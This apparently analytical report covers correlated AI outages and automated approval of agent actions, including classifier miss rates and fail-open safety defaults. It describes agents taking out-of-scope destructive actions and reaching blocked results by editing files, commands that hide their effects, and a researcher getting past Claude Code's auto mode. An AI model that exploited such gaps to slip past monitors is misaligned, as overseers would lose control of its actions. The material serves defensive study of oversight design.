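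A surge could still have made a routing fault worse. OpenAI (2026) reports that on 14 July a change to its own web routing concentrated traffic on a small part of its capacity, causing an overload that lasted about 40 minutes. Extra users would do more harm than usual during such a fault. Hourly traffic figures for 3 September would settle the question, but OpenAI does not seem to have released any.

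ChatGPT's part was most plausibly a coincidence. OpenAI had failures on at least five days between 14 and 25 July, or one every 2.4 days. At that rate, the chance that one begins during a given 173-minute Claude outage is about 5%. Claude had at least two long incidents in August, one of seven hours and one of more than three. If Claude had two long incidents every month, an OpenAI failure would begin during one of them about once in ten months. July was a bad month for OpenAI, so its usual failure rate is probably lower, but chance is still enough to explain such an overlap.

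The overlap between Claude and ChatGPT is also compatible with independent failures over a longer period. Two independent services that are each down 1% of the time would share an average of 4.3 minutes of downtime a month. Because outages last for hours, this shared downtime would come in infrequent, longer overlaps, and one 93-minute overlap every 21 months would produce the same average. For three independent services with the same 1% downtime, a 93-minute overlap would equal about 180 years of expected joint downtime. Two linked failures and one coincidence are therefore much more plausible than three unrelated failures.

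### How a running data centre loses power or cooling

SpaceXAI didn't say whether the fault in Memphis involved power, cooling, networking or something else. Any of these can stop a site even when all its chips work.

Most large data centres take high-voltage electricity from the grid and reduce the voltage with transformers. If this supply fails, the batteries in an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) carry the load for a few minutes while generators start. A control system has to move the load to the generators before the batteries run out. The chillers and water pumps need electricity too, and without them the servers overheat.

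On 7 February 2026, this sequence failed at a data centre in Microsoft's West US region, according to the company's *Azure status history* (2026). A transformer on the site broke at 07:52 UTC, although the grid was still working. The generators started, but the control system failed to transfer the load to them, and the batteries lasted six minutes.

| Time (UTC) | State of the site |
|---|---|
| 07:58 | All power lost |
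| 09:31 | Generators power 90% of the server racks |
| 11:29 | Generators power the whole site |
| 19:05 | Storage recovers |
| 23:30 | Computing recovers |
| 04:24 the next day | All services recover |

The site had full power again after three and a half hours, but customers had trouble for more than twenty hours. Servers couldn't finish starting until they could reach their storage, some network switches didn't come back, and the large number of automatic repairs slowed the whole recovery. An operator that expects a backup generator to limit an outage to a few minutes is overlooking the time systems can take to recover after power returns.

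Microsoft's list of affected services includes virtual machines and Kubernetes, a system for running many programs across many servers. Operators commonly use both for agents' tools and sandboxes. The list doesn't include Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. The failure delayed monitoring data and affected Microsoft Defender for Cloud Apps, a security product. If an operator's agents ran elsewhere but sent their logs to this site, the agents could have kept working while the operator couldn't see what they were doing.

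A power fault can also cause a cooling failure, as happened at Brookhaven National Laboratory on 29 August 2025. According to the laboratory's *Time Meeting 9-02-2025* (2025), part of an uninterruptible power supply blew and cut 1.2 megawatts of power. Every chiller and water pump shut down and the room overheated, so staff had to turn off computers that still had power. The laboratory uses the site for scientific computing, so no commercial AI service depended on it.

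AI data centres also strain the equipment that powers them, because their demand for electricity swings when thousands of chips work in step. Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) cites an unnamed person who said that gas turbines at Colossus in Memphis had developed cracks, and reports that the owner had installed batteries to smooth the load. Andrew Cunningham, who runs the hydrogen company GeoPura, described cracked turbines at much smaller sites in Britain. He has a commercial interest in the problem, because GeoPura supplies fuel for equipment that smooths power.

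When a data center generates its own electricity, that changes which failures it shares with other sites. Colossus 2 gets power from SpaceXAI's own gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi, according to Scientific American. This makes it less vulnerable to problems on the public grid but more vulnerable to problems with the turbines.

### When the grid and a data centre part company

A grid operator must keep supply and demand in balance from moment to moment. When demand threatens to exceed supply, the operator asks power stations to produce more and, as a last resort, orders utilities to cut customers off, as The Wall Street Journal's *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026) explains. A Texas law of 2025, Senate Bill 6, requires most new users of 75 megawatts or more to let the grid operator disconnect them during such an emergency. A disconnected data centre has to stop unless it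 has enough generators and fuel to keep running.

The more striking events so far have been data centres disconnecting themselves from the grid. Many sites switch to backup power automatically when they detect a disturbance on the grid. In February 2025, about 40 data centres in Virginia did this at once after a fault on a high-voltage line, and about 70 had done so in July 2024, according to the investment blog Awesome Capital (2026). This left the grid with more power than it could use. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states, managed both events, but its senior vice-president Mike Bryson worries about a disconnection of 3,000 or 5,000 megawatts. In the summer of 2026, lights flickered from Washington to Chicago after a single data centre disconnected, according to 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build*.

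No AI provider seems to have reported an outage from any of these events, as one would expect if the backups worked. But a grid fault tests the backup at every site in a region at once. If each of 40 sites had an independent 2% chance of failing to switch to backup power properly, as a Microsoft site did in February 2026, the chance that at least one would lose power is 1 − 0.98^40, or 55%. Two providers with servers in northern Virginia share this risk even if they have no supplier in common.

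### Shared clouds and networks

The clearest case of a single fault disrupting rival AI companies is the Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025, which affected both ChatGPT and Claude. Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, and about a fifth of the world's sites use it. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) puts the downtime at about five and a half hours.

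The outage began when Cloudflare changed the permissions on a database, which then produced duplicate entries in a file that Cloudflare's software uses to recognise bots. The file doubled in size and went out to every machine in the network, as Cloudflare's chief executive Matthew Prince explained in a post that Willison (2025) quotes. The software had a fixed limit on the file's size and crashed when the file exceeded it, so more chips at OpenAI and Anthropic would not have helped.

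On 23 July 2026, a fault at a cloud company disrupted OpenAI and many smaller services. OpenAI (2026) reports that, starting at 7:44 a.m. Pacific time, routine maintenance at an "infrastructure provider" removed network routes from more devices than intended. ChatGPT, Codex and the API all had errors. When service began to recover, the provider's automatic defences against floods of hostile traffic started dropping OpenAI's traffic, and the disruption lasted until 2:26 p.m.

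The provider, which OpenAI doesn't name, was almost certainly Microsoft's Azure. According to Petri's *Microsoft*, an article on Microsoft's own review, Azure's West US region failed at the same minute because a maintenance bug had removed routes from too many devices. *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage* (Barua, 2026) describes a wave of failures at software companies that depended on the region. An agent could therefore have lost its model and several of its tools at once, even if its operator had bought them from different companies.

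Maintenance by suppliers also contributed to two OpenAI failures earlier that week. On 19 July it reduced the capacity of a service that identifies users, according to OpenAI, and on 21 July it briefly stopped people from logging in, though OpenAI says the models kept answering. The failures of 14 and 25 July came from OpenAI's own routing and configuration changes, according to OpenAI in the case of 25 July. So three of the five failures began with a supplier. Five failures are too few to give a reliable share, but three in five is far above the 10% that was already enough to invalidate the independence calculation. A supplier's failure affects a backup only when the backup uses the same supplier, which an operator often can't find out.

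Using several regions of one cloud costs less than using several providers, and it protects against some faults. On 29 September 2026, Azure OpenAI failed for almost six hours, but only in the Sweden Central region. According to Microsoft, a software update emptied a cache, which raised traffic to a service behind it to 20 times the normal level, and automatic health checks then kept restarting the overloaded servers. A customer that could send its requests to another region would have avoided most of the outage.

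Other faults affect more than one region. On 29 May, Azure OpenAI had failures in several regions at once for almost seven and a half hours, according to Pingoru's *Azure Status Alert* (2026). Microsoft reports that the service had begun to recover when retries overloaded it again. In February, a service that handles logins for software became overloaded in Azure's East US region. Azure's automatic failover then retried the failed requests so aggressively in West US that the service failed there too. Earlier in the same incident, GitHub's Copilot coding agent, automated code review and security scanning had stopped working.

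Two providers might also fail together because they install the same urgent security patch. In November 2026, several large organisations had serious outages within a week, including Microsoft, whose email service failed, and the US Federal Aviation Administration. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the US Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, said authorities blamed companies' patching of vulnerabilities on a larger scale, many of them found by AI models. None of the organisations was an AI provider, and Microsoft attributed its own failure to two bugs, one of them three months old. Clayton's explanation is reasonable but hasn't been shown to be correct for most of these outages.

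### A customer whose two providers failed together

Wolfia, whose software uses AI to answer questionnaires, used two AI providers, but its questionnaire tool and chat agent still worked poorly for about 45 minutes on 16 April 2026. Wolfia's *Degraded AI features* (2026) attributes this to an Azure OpenAI outage in one region and simultaneous rate limits on Claude. Service recovered after Wolfia sent its OpenAI traffic to a healthy region and Claude began accepting requests again.

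The two problems may have been connected. If Wolfia's software sent its OpenAI work to Claude when Azure failed, the extra requests could have used up Wolfia's Claude quota. Wolfia doesn't give the order of events, though, and Claude may already have been limiting requests. In either case, Wolfia couldn't get enough capacity from its backup.

The fleet of 200 agents described earlier could have the same problem. Suppose its operator divides the agents equally between two providers, each with a quota of 10 million uncached input tokens a minute. If one provider fails and its 100 agents switch immediately, the other provider has none of their earlier text in its cache. Their first calls total 100 × 119,000 = 11.9 million uncached tokens, which exceeds the quota, so some will fail even if the second provider has spare hardware. Moving the agents over several minutes would avoid this, if the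 operator had planned it before the outage.

Wolfia responded by spreading its OpenAI traffic across seven US Azure regions instead of one, which it says gave it about five times the capacity. This was sensible for a fault like the one it had just had, but it gives much less protection when several regions fail, as happened to Azure OpenAI six weeks later, on 29 May. Wolfia's announcement doesn't mention a larger Claude quota, which would have dealt with the other half of the problem.

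Ticong recommends testing a backup by temporarily removing the main model from a workflow and seeing whether people can still finish the same task. This can reveal missing logins, lost context, incompatible software and wrong permissions. Permissions need particular care with agents because an operator may have built its approval rules around one provider's tools. If the backup agent runs under looser rules, its work during the outage gets fewer checks.

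### Regulators, insurers and dependence on a few providers

Financial regulators began to warn about concentration among AI suppliers before the outages of 2026. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the large economies, said in November 2024 that banks' reliance on a few suppliers of AI hardware, cloud services and models could let one supplier's failure spread through the financial system. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised a similar concern in April 2025, especially about cases where banks could not switch suppliers quickly.

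Direct supervision has so far concentrated on cloud companies. In November 2025, EU authorities published their first list of critical technology suppliers to finance. The 19 companies on it included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Supervising the cloud companies partly fills this gap, because a fault at one of them can also stop an AI provider. But it wouldn't cover a fault inside a model company's own routing system or at a site like Memphis.

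Insurers care whether customers' losses share a cause because this affects how much they might have to pay in a single year. Suppose 1,000 customers each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million to an AI outage. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all 1,000 customers depend on one provider and lose the money together, the expected cost is the same, but the insurer pays $1 billion in one year in 100, on average, and nothing in the others. In November 2025 an executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of losses at once from one AI provider's mistake.

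An insurer would need to know which providers share sites and suppliers to price this risk, and an operator needs the same information to choose a backup. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro after the September outages that companies can't judge their dependence on a few suppliers when providers leave overlapping failures unexplained. The sites that providers share can also change quickly. At the start of 2026 Claude and Grok had no known site in common, but by June Anthropic was leasing two of SpaceX's data centres in Memphis. Either company will be able to end those leases at short notice in 2027. An operator that checked its providers' independence only once could easily be wrong six months later.

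## Whether automated checks can replace human approval

If a model can approve an agent's actions, an operator that is short of reviewers can buy more computing instead. Two of the largest providers already offer automated approval. In March 2026 Anthropic released auto mode, in which a classifier decides which actions Claude Code may take, and in August it began making auto mode the default. OpenAI released a similar system for Codex in April.

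### How auto mode handles an action

Suppose an engineer asks Claude Code to clean up a project's old branches (parallel versions of its code), and the agent decides to delete several from the company's shared server. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code goes through these steps and stops at the first one that settles the matter:

1. It looks for a rule that the engineer or the company has written. A rule can allow an action, forbid it or insist on a person's approval. Auto mode ignores rules that would allow almost anything, such as one that lets every Python program run.
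2. It lets the agent read files, and edit those in the project's folder, without a check. Some files are protected, including Claude Code's own settings, and edits to them go on to the next step.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands and web requests.

Deleting shared branches takes a shell command, so the classifier decides whether to allow it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. The classifier first gives a one-word answer, leaning towards blocking. If that answer is to block, it reasons step by step and makes the final decision. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something bad, or the results of tool calls, where an attacker might have planted instructions. In this example, the classifier should block the deletion because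 the engineer may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the engineer for approval, and auto mode resumes once the engineer approves an action. In an unattended run, no one is there to approve the action, so it stays blocked and the agent keeps working, according to Anthropic.

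Ordinary work should rarely reach the limit of 20 blocks. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of employees' real actions, and at that rate an agent would reach 20 wrong blocks after about 5,000 checks. In an outside test with vague requests, the rate was about 32%, so an agent would reach the limit after about 63 checks. People are still the backup, and unclear tasks take up the most of their attention.

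### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with people. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

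The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of them. Anthropic reports the totals and the two kinds of disagreement, and the other figures in the table can be calculated from these.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If these testers had checked every command the classifier allowed, the share of commands caught would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. They blocked 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, compared with about 16 at their average rate, so they did worse than usual on the commands for which a second check would have been most useful.

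People also got worse as a session went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Mackworth found a similar decline in 1948 in people watching a dial. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, part of the drop may have occurred because testers who clicked faster were more likely to reach 50 prompts.

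### Prompts that users approve or switch off

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. The high approval rate is weak evidence that users are careless, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests.

By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. They may prefer a different design, so the two rates don't measure the same thing, but people evidently read plans. That gives some support to reviewing a plan once instead of approving every step.

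Many users no longer review individual actions. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users have either used that setting or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. About half of command-line users have written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allow almost any command. These users gave up a check to save their attention, though no outage or quota forced them to. Auto mode is a clear improvement for them.

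### What the study leaves out

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it sells more when agents run for longer. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed something. An engineer whose own database was at risk might check commands more closely. But knowing they were being evaluated could have made the testers more careful than usual.

A more serious gap is that the study had no second group of testers who were told to look out for dangerous commands. It compares the classifier with people who click out of habit, and the classifier's advantage over an attentive expert could be much smaller or nonexistent. Anthropic's engineers wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

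The study also gives no false-alarm rate, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The 0.4% figure comes from different data and an earlier version of the classifier.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users choose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on live systems. If many engineers do the same, manual sessions would contain seriously harmful actions more often even if the two kinds of check were equally good.

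### How often the classifier misses

In March Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% but also blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage cut those false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted the extra misses in return for fewer interruptions. In most of the misses its engineers examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said earlier as permission.

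Outside researchers have tested this weakness. For *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues wrote 128 deliberately vague requests for tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reused those requests in November with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a Chinese coding agent.

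| Test of auto mode's classifier | Bad actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | not given |
| Anthropic, the tester study | 11% | not given |
| Ji and colleagues, vague requests | 70% | 32% |
| Yang and colleagues, vague requests | 67% | 42% |
| Yang and colleagues, the same actions with the limits stated | 8% | 2% |

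Ji and colleagues' figure rises to 81% when it includes actions that never reached the classifier. More than a third of the changes the agent made were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode exempts from the classifier's checks. When the usual command for a clean-up wasn't available, the agent often got the same result by editing a file. Ji and colleagues say their test doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose much harder cases.

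The classifier is also inconsistent. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 out-of-scope actions to it three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. The checkers in Codex and Qwen Code did worse on their own agents' actions, missing 93% and 80%.

The vague requests seem to have been so hard because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned (last row of the table). For example, one user asked an agent to delete old experiment files without saying that it should delete only the user's own files. A cautious checker could have stopped and asked, but it couldn't have known the answer. The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating which files, jobs or services the agent could touch. In 384 new runs with that sentence, the agents themselves proposed no out-of-scope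 actions.

A stronger model didn't make up for the missing sentence about what the agent may touch. Codex's checker missed 77 of 84 out-of-scope actions with its usual model and 82 with the stronger one. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions from another test, up from 23. Automated checks can therefore replace the person who reads each command, but someone still has to briefly state at the start what the agent may touch.

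### Commands that hide what they do

A classifier that reads only the text of a command can't always predict what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", which normally deletes temporary files. But a file in the project determines what the command deletes, and a faulty or malicious version of that file could make it delete the source code.

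Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool did hidden damage. With Claude Code in auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. The researchers then replaced its classifier with their own system, Caper, which first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and shows the approving model what changed. The share of tasks ending in harm fell to 6.9%. The tests used an OpenAI model as the approver and a Chinese model as the agent, so the rates may differ with Anthropic's models. The researchers also designed these tasks around the weakness that Caper addresses. On another group's benchmark, the improvement was smaller, from 14.8% to 10.0%. Caper can undo changes to files but can't recall a message that has left the machine, so the network must be switched off or simulated while it tries a command.

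It is harder to judge how well automated checks stop deliberate attacks. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack an agent through planted instructions succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Anthropic's latest models gave in to only 0.09% of the attempts without auto mode, so the result is stronger evidence about the models than about the check. Willison, an independent developer, wanted more confirmation from outside the company. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that, within weeks, a security researcher got past auto mode in most of a small number of attempts.

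### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex normally runs in a sandbox and asks for approval only for actions outside it, such as reaching the internet. Auto-review sends those requests to a second agent. Unlike Claude Code's classifier, this reviewer can see the results of tool calls and look things up, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. Auto-review stops the first agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

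*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 needed approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask a person.

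These proportions can be applied to the fleet of 200 agents described earlier, which makes 72,000 model calls an hour. If each call leads to about one action, manual approval would produce about 5,200 requests an hour, enough to occupy 43 teams that can each review 120 items an hour. In practice, most of the agents would sit idle waiting for an answer. With Auto-review, people would get about 22 requests an hour, less than a fifth of one team's capacity.

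The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox, which it doesn't check. They also report that stronger models made better reviewers in OpenAI's tests. Yang and colleagues didn't find this, probably because their requests left out information any reviewer would have needed.

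### Tokens, delay and who pays

Each check sends the classifier part of the conversation and the proposed action, and the agent must wait for the answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says this may have "a small impact on token consumption, cost, and latency". The design limits the cost because most checks end after the classifier outputs one word, and the second stage reuses nearly all of the first stage's input from the cache.

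Checks could still add many tokens across a fleet. Suppose half of the 1,200 model calls that the 200 agents make each minute lead to a check, and each check sends 10,000 tokens. Before any caching, the checks would add 6 million input tokens a minute, or 25%, to the agents' own 24 million.

Anthropic hasn't published a typical delay. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Caper took a median of 3.2 seconds to decide, plus about half a second to run an approved command in its sandbox. A task with 100 checked commands would take about six minutes longer. Caper's model calls cost about 2 cents a task. In the earlier Contrast Security example, an hour of human checking cost about $72, so one minute would cost about as much as Caper's checks on 60 tasks.

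Since 7 August, Anthropic has paid for the classifier's tokens on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Enterprise customers and those who use the API or a cloud company still pay for separate classifier calls, though Anthropic said in August that it planned to end those charges. It has also begun to run some checks on its own servers as part of the agent's ordinary calls, so those checks add no separate calls to bill. The checks use the provider's capacity regardless of who pays for them.

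Automating approvals can also create more work for reviewers elsewhere. Anthropic says that users of auto mode at its business customers produce about 25% more pull requests, though keen users may have adopted it first. A 25% rise would overload the review team in the earlier example if the team was already receiving 100 changes an hour. At Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, an engineer told Vorwerck that an agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests in the morning. Someone still had to read that code, even though nobody had to approve the agent's commands overnight.

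### Keeping people on high-stakes changes

Anthropic recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers use). A miss rate acceptable for files an engineer can restore may be too high for a company's main database. If an agent tried to destroy the database once a year and the classifier missed 17% of such attempts, the company would lose it about once every six years. A careful person who caught half of the misses would reduce that to about once every 12 years. A person may also know things that aren't in the conversation, such as which database is live or whose jobs are running on a shared machine.

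Some of Anthropic's customers already divide the work this way. Kunsman checks each tool call by hand when a session involves live systems. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

But turning the prompts back on isn't enough. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that 61% of those who carefully review most or all of an agent's code often approve at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers in safety-critical work reported doing this more often than others for six of the survey's seven types of action, so high stakes alone don't make people careful.

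An operator can instead write rules for the few irreversible commands. In Claude Code, a rule can require human approval for a command even in auto mode, or block it in every mode. Rules are safer than telling the agent "don't deploy" in conversation. The classifier will respect that instruction, but the instruction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation.

Reviewers who see only a handful of prompts a day would avoid the decline that Anthropic saw after 50 prompts. But even early in a session, its testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands, so reviewers also need to know which prompts are serious and have time to check what each command would do.

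## What happens to a safety check when it cannot run

Any automated check sometimes stops working because its model is overloaded, its connection drops or someone has set it up wrongly. A setting determines what the agent may do in the meantime, and the software vendor usually picks the default. If the default is to fail open, the agent keeps working without the check. Many vendors state the default in their documentation.

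### Microsoft's filter and its check on tool calls

Azure OpenAI runs classifiers on a model's input and output to detect hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm and, optionally, attempts to hijack the model. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, as it stood in October 2024, a request would still complete without filtering if the filter was down or too slow. The calling program would receive HTTP status 200, which normally indicates success, and a note reading "The contents are not filtered".

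The default had not changed by April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, which advises developers to check every response for the note. A program that doesn't check will treat unfiltered text as if it had been filtered.

Letting output through when the safety check cannot run is defensible for a chatbot, because most answers are harmless, the model's training still leads it to refuse many bad requests, and a person reads the result. It is harder to defend for an agent, which may act on the text before anyone sees it.

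A problem with the settings of Azure's content filter can stop a customer's work, although a problem with the filter itself would let it continue. Khazraie Zamanpour (2026), in *Your request contains invalid content filter policy. Please provide a valid policy*, reported that a customer began getting invalid filter policy errors from every model on 31 March 2026.

Microsoft made a similar choice in Copilot Studio, its tool for building company agents. A company can connect an outside security service that reviews each tool call before it runs. Microsoft's September 2025 announcement gave the service one second to respond, after which the agent "assumes approval and continues". In later preview documentation, administrators can block the request instead, but the default is still to allow it. The setting applies to late answers as well as errors, according to CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot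 Studio Collector*, the documentation for one such service.

Copilot Studio's one-second limit is very short for a check that has to reason. Caper, the system described earlier that first tries each command in an isolated copy, took a median of 3.2 seconds to decide. More than half of its decisions would come too late in Copilot Studio, and with the default setting the tools would already have run. Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime* describes Defender as inspecting tool calls before the agent runs any actions, but under the default setting that is true only when Defender answers in time. Copilot Studio's built-in protections against planted instructions don't depend on the outside service, so a late answer removes only one layer of checking.

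### Claude Code's classifier

Claude Code's auto mode fails closed when its classifier is unavailable. Anthropic's *错误参考*, the Chinese edition of its error reference from October 2026, lists five causes that Claude Code can identify: a rate limit, an overload, a server error, a timeout and a failed connection. Any action that needs the classifier's approval stays blocked in all five cases. Reads and project edits skip the classifier, so during an outage the agent could find a bug and write the fix, but it could run the tests only if the engineer had already written a rule allowing that command.

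The classifier normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5, even when the agent uses a larger model. Once the classifier's first request in a session succeeds, Anthropic keeps the same classifier model for the rest of that session. An overload of Sonnet 5 alone can therefore stop an agent whose own model is still working. The September outages mostly affected the larger models, so many agents would have lost access to their own model before they lost the classifier.

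A conversation can also grow too long for the classifier to read. In an interactive session, Claude Code asks the engineer to approve the action. In an unattended run, nobody is there to approve it. In May 2026, Anthropic had Claude Code end the run, because the conversation would only get longer and retrying could not succeed. By October, Claude Code instead skipped the action and continued the run. This lets the agent do whatever work it still can, but it might continue for hours without being able to finish its task.

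Anthropic moved in the other direction for checks that run on its own servers. When a check returned no verdict, Claude Code used to deny the action and let the agent continue, no matter how often this happened. It now stops the agent after ten such responses in a row. Neither change allows an unchecked action to run.

There is one exception, where Claude Code fails open with a warning. When a subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did. If a separate safety filter blocks that review, Claude Code still returns the subagent's results, but warns that the work has not been reviewed and should be treated as untrusted. The risk is smaller than in Copilot Studio because the classifier has already checked the subagent's actions one by one, but the warning goes to another model and works only if that model acts on it.

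An agent also needs to know whether a check failed to run or rejected the action. An agent that mistakes an outage for a rejection may waste effort on a different route to the same result when it only had to wait. OpenAI reports timeouts in Codex's Auto-review separately from denials, and Codex tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe.

### Gateways and separately sold checks

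Operators can also buy a check from a security company and attach it to a gateway. In the LiteLLM gateway, what happens by default when a check fails to finish depends on which company's check is attached. According to LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, the gateway gives that check 30 seconds by default and lets the request through if the check fails to finish. LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS* describes a Palo Alto Networks check that gets 10 seconds and blocks the request on failure. LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* describes another check that blocks on failure. An operator who replaced one of these checks with another could unintentionally change whether requests get through during an outage.

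Fiddler, which sells monitoring for AI systems, has opposite defaults for two kinds of failure. The gateway blocks a request if it can't reach Fiddler's service, but lets the request through if the service answers and one of its internal checks has timed out or failed. An overload could cause either problem, so an operator who wants to be sure that unchecked requests are blocked has to set both options. Fiddler warns that older versions of LiteLLM silently ignore some of these settings. The only way to be confident that the settings work is to switch off the check in a test environment and see what the gateway does.

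LangWatch, which makes another gateway, replaces the model's answer with an error when its output check is unavailable, though operators can turn this off for low-stakes traffic. A small project called Acteon also blocks by default. Its developers at Penserai reason that someone who turns on a safety check expects an action to be blocked if the check didn't run.

| Check | What it examines | Default when it cannot run |
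|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI's filter | text | lets it through, with a note |
| Copilot Studio's outside check | tool calls | lets them run |
| Gray Swan, through LiteLLM | text | lets it through |
| Fiddler, through LiteLLM | text | blocks if unreachable, lets it through if an internal check fails |
| Palo Alto Networks, through LiteLLM | text | blocks |
| Vigil Guard, through LiteLLM | text | blocks |
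| LangWatch's output check | text | blocks |
| Acteon | actions | blocks |
| Claude Code's auto mode | actions | blocks |

When a check cannot run, the defaults in these nine products are not consistently stricter where more harm is possible. Copilot Studio lets tool calls run unchecked, though a tool call may delete data, while LangWatch withholds an answer that a person might only have read. Nine products are too few to show what is usual across the industry.

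### Checks that run alongside the output

Waiting for a check delays every reply, so some products run it while the model is still working. LiteLLM can run Gray Swan's check before, during or after the model call. Azure can send an answer in pieces as the model writes it and stop when the filter detects something harmful, but the reader keeps the pieces already sent.

A check that runs alongside an agent's output may stop the agent partway, which is usually harmless for an answer but not for a database deletion. The agent's program therefore has to hold the tool call until the verdict arrives, and it needs a rule for when no verdict comes. LangWatch advises operators who want to control tool calls to check the details of the call beforehand instead of relying on LangWatch's output check. A monitor that only raises an alert afterwards in effect lets every action through, because the action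 has finished by the time anyone reads the alert.

### How Kubernetes handles the same choice

Kubernetes, a server-management system, lets operators choose what happens when a safety check cannot run. An operator can attach an outside check called an admission webhook, which Kubernetes consults before accepting a change such as starting a new program. If the webhook doesn't respond within a time limit, 10 seconds by default, Kubernetes follows the failure policy set for that webhook, which is either "Fail" (reject the change) or "Ignore" (accept it). The early test version defaulted to "Ignore", and the stable version, released in 2019, changed the default to "Fail".

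A webhook that fails closed can block its own recovery, a well-known problem. The webhook often runs as a program inside Kubernetes, so if it crashes while every new program needs its approval, Kubernetes can't start a replacement. Engineers avoid this by exempting the webhook and the core system programs from the check. An operator could have the same problem if its agents maintain the servers that run the classifier checking their actions. If the classifier crashed, a person with separate access would have to restart it.

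### A check that is down 1% of the time

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and the check is unavailable 1% of the time, or 14.4 minutes a day. If the actions are evenly spread, the outage affects 100 of them, which go ahead unchecked if the check fails open and have to wait if it fails closed.

To estimate the harm the unchecked actions might do, suppose that 10 of the 10,000 are harmful and that a working classifier misses 17% of harmful actions, as in Anthropic's March test.

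| Check unavailable | Actions affected a day | Harmful actions let through a day, failing open |
|---|---|---|
| never | 0 | 1.70 |
| 1% of the time | 100 | 1.78 |
| 10% of the time | 1,000 | 2.53 |
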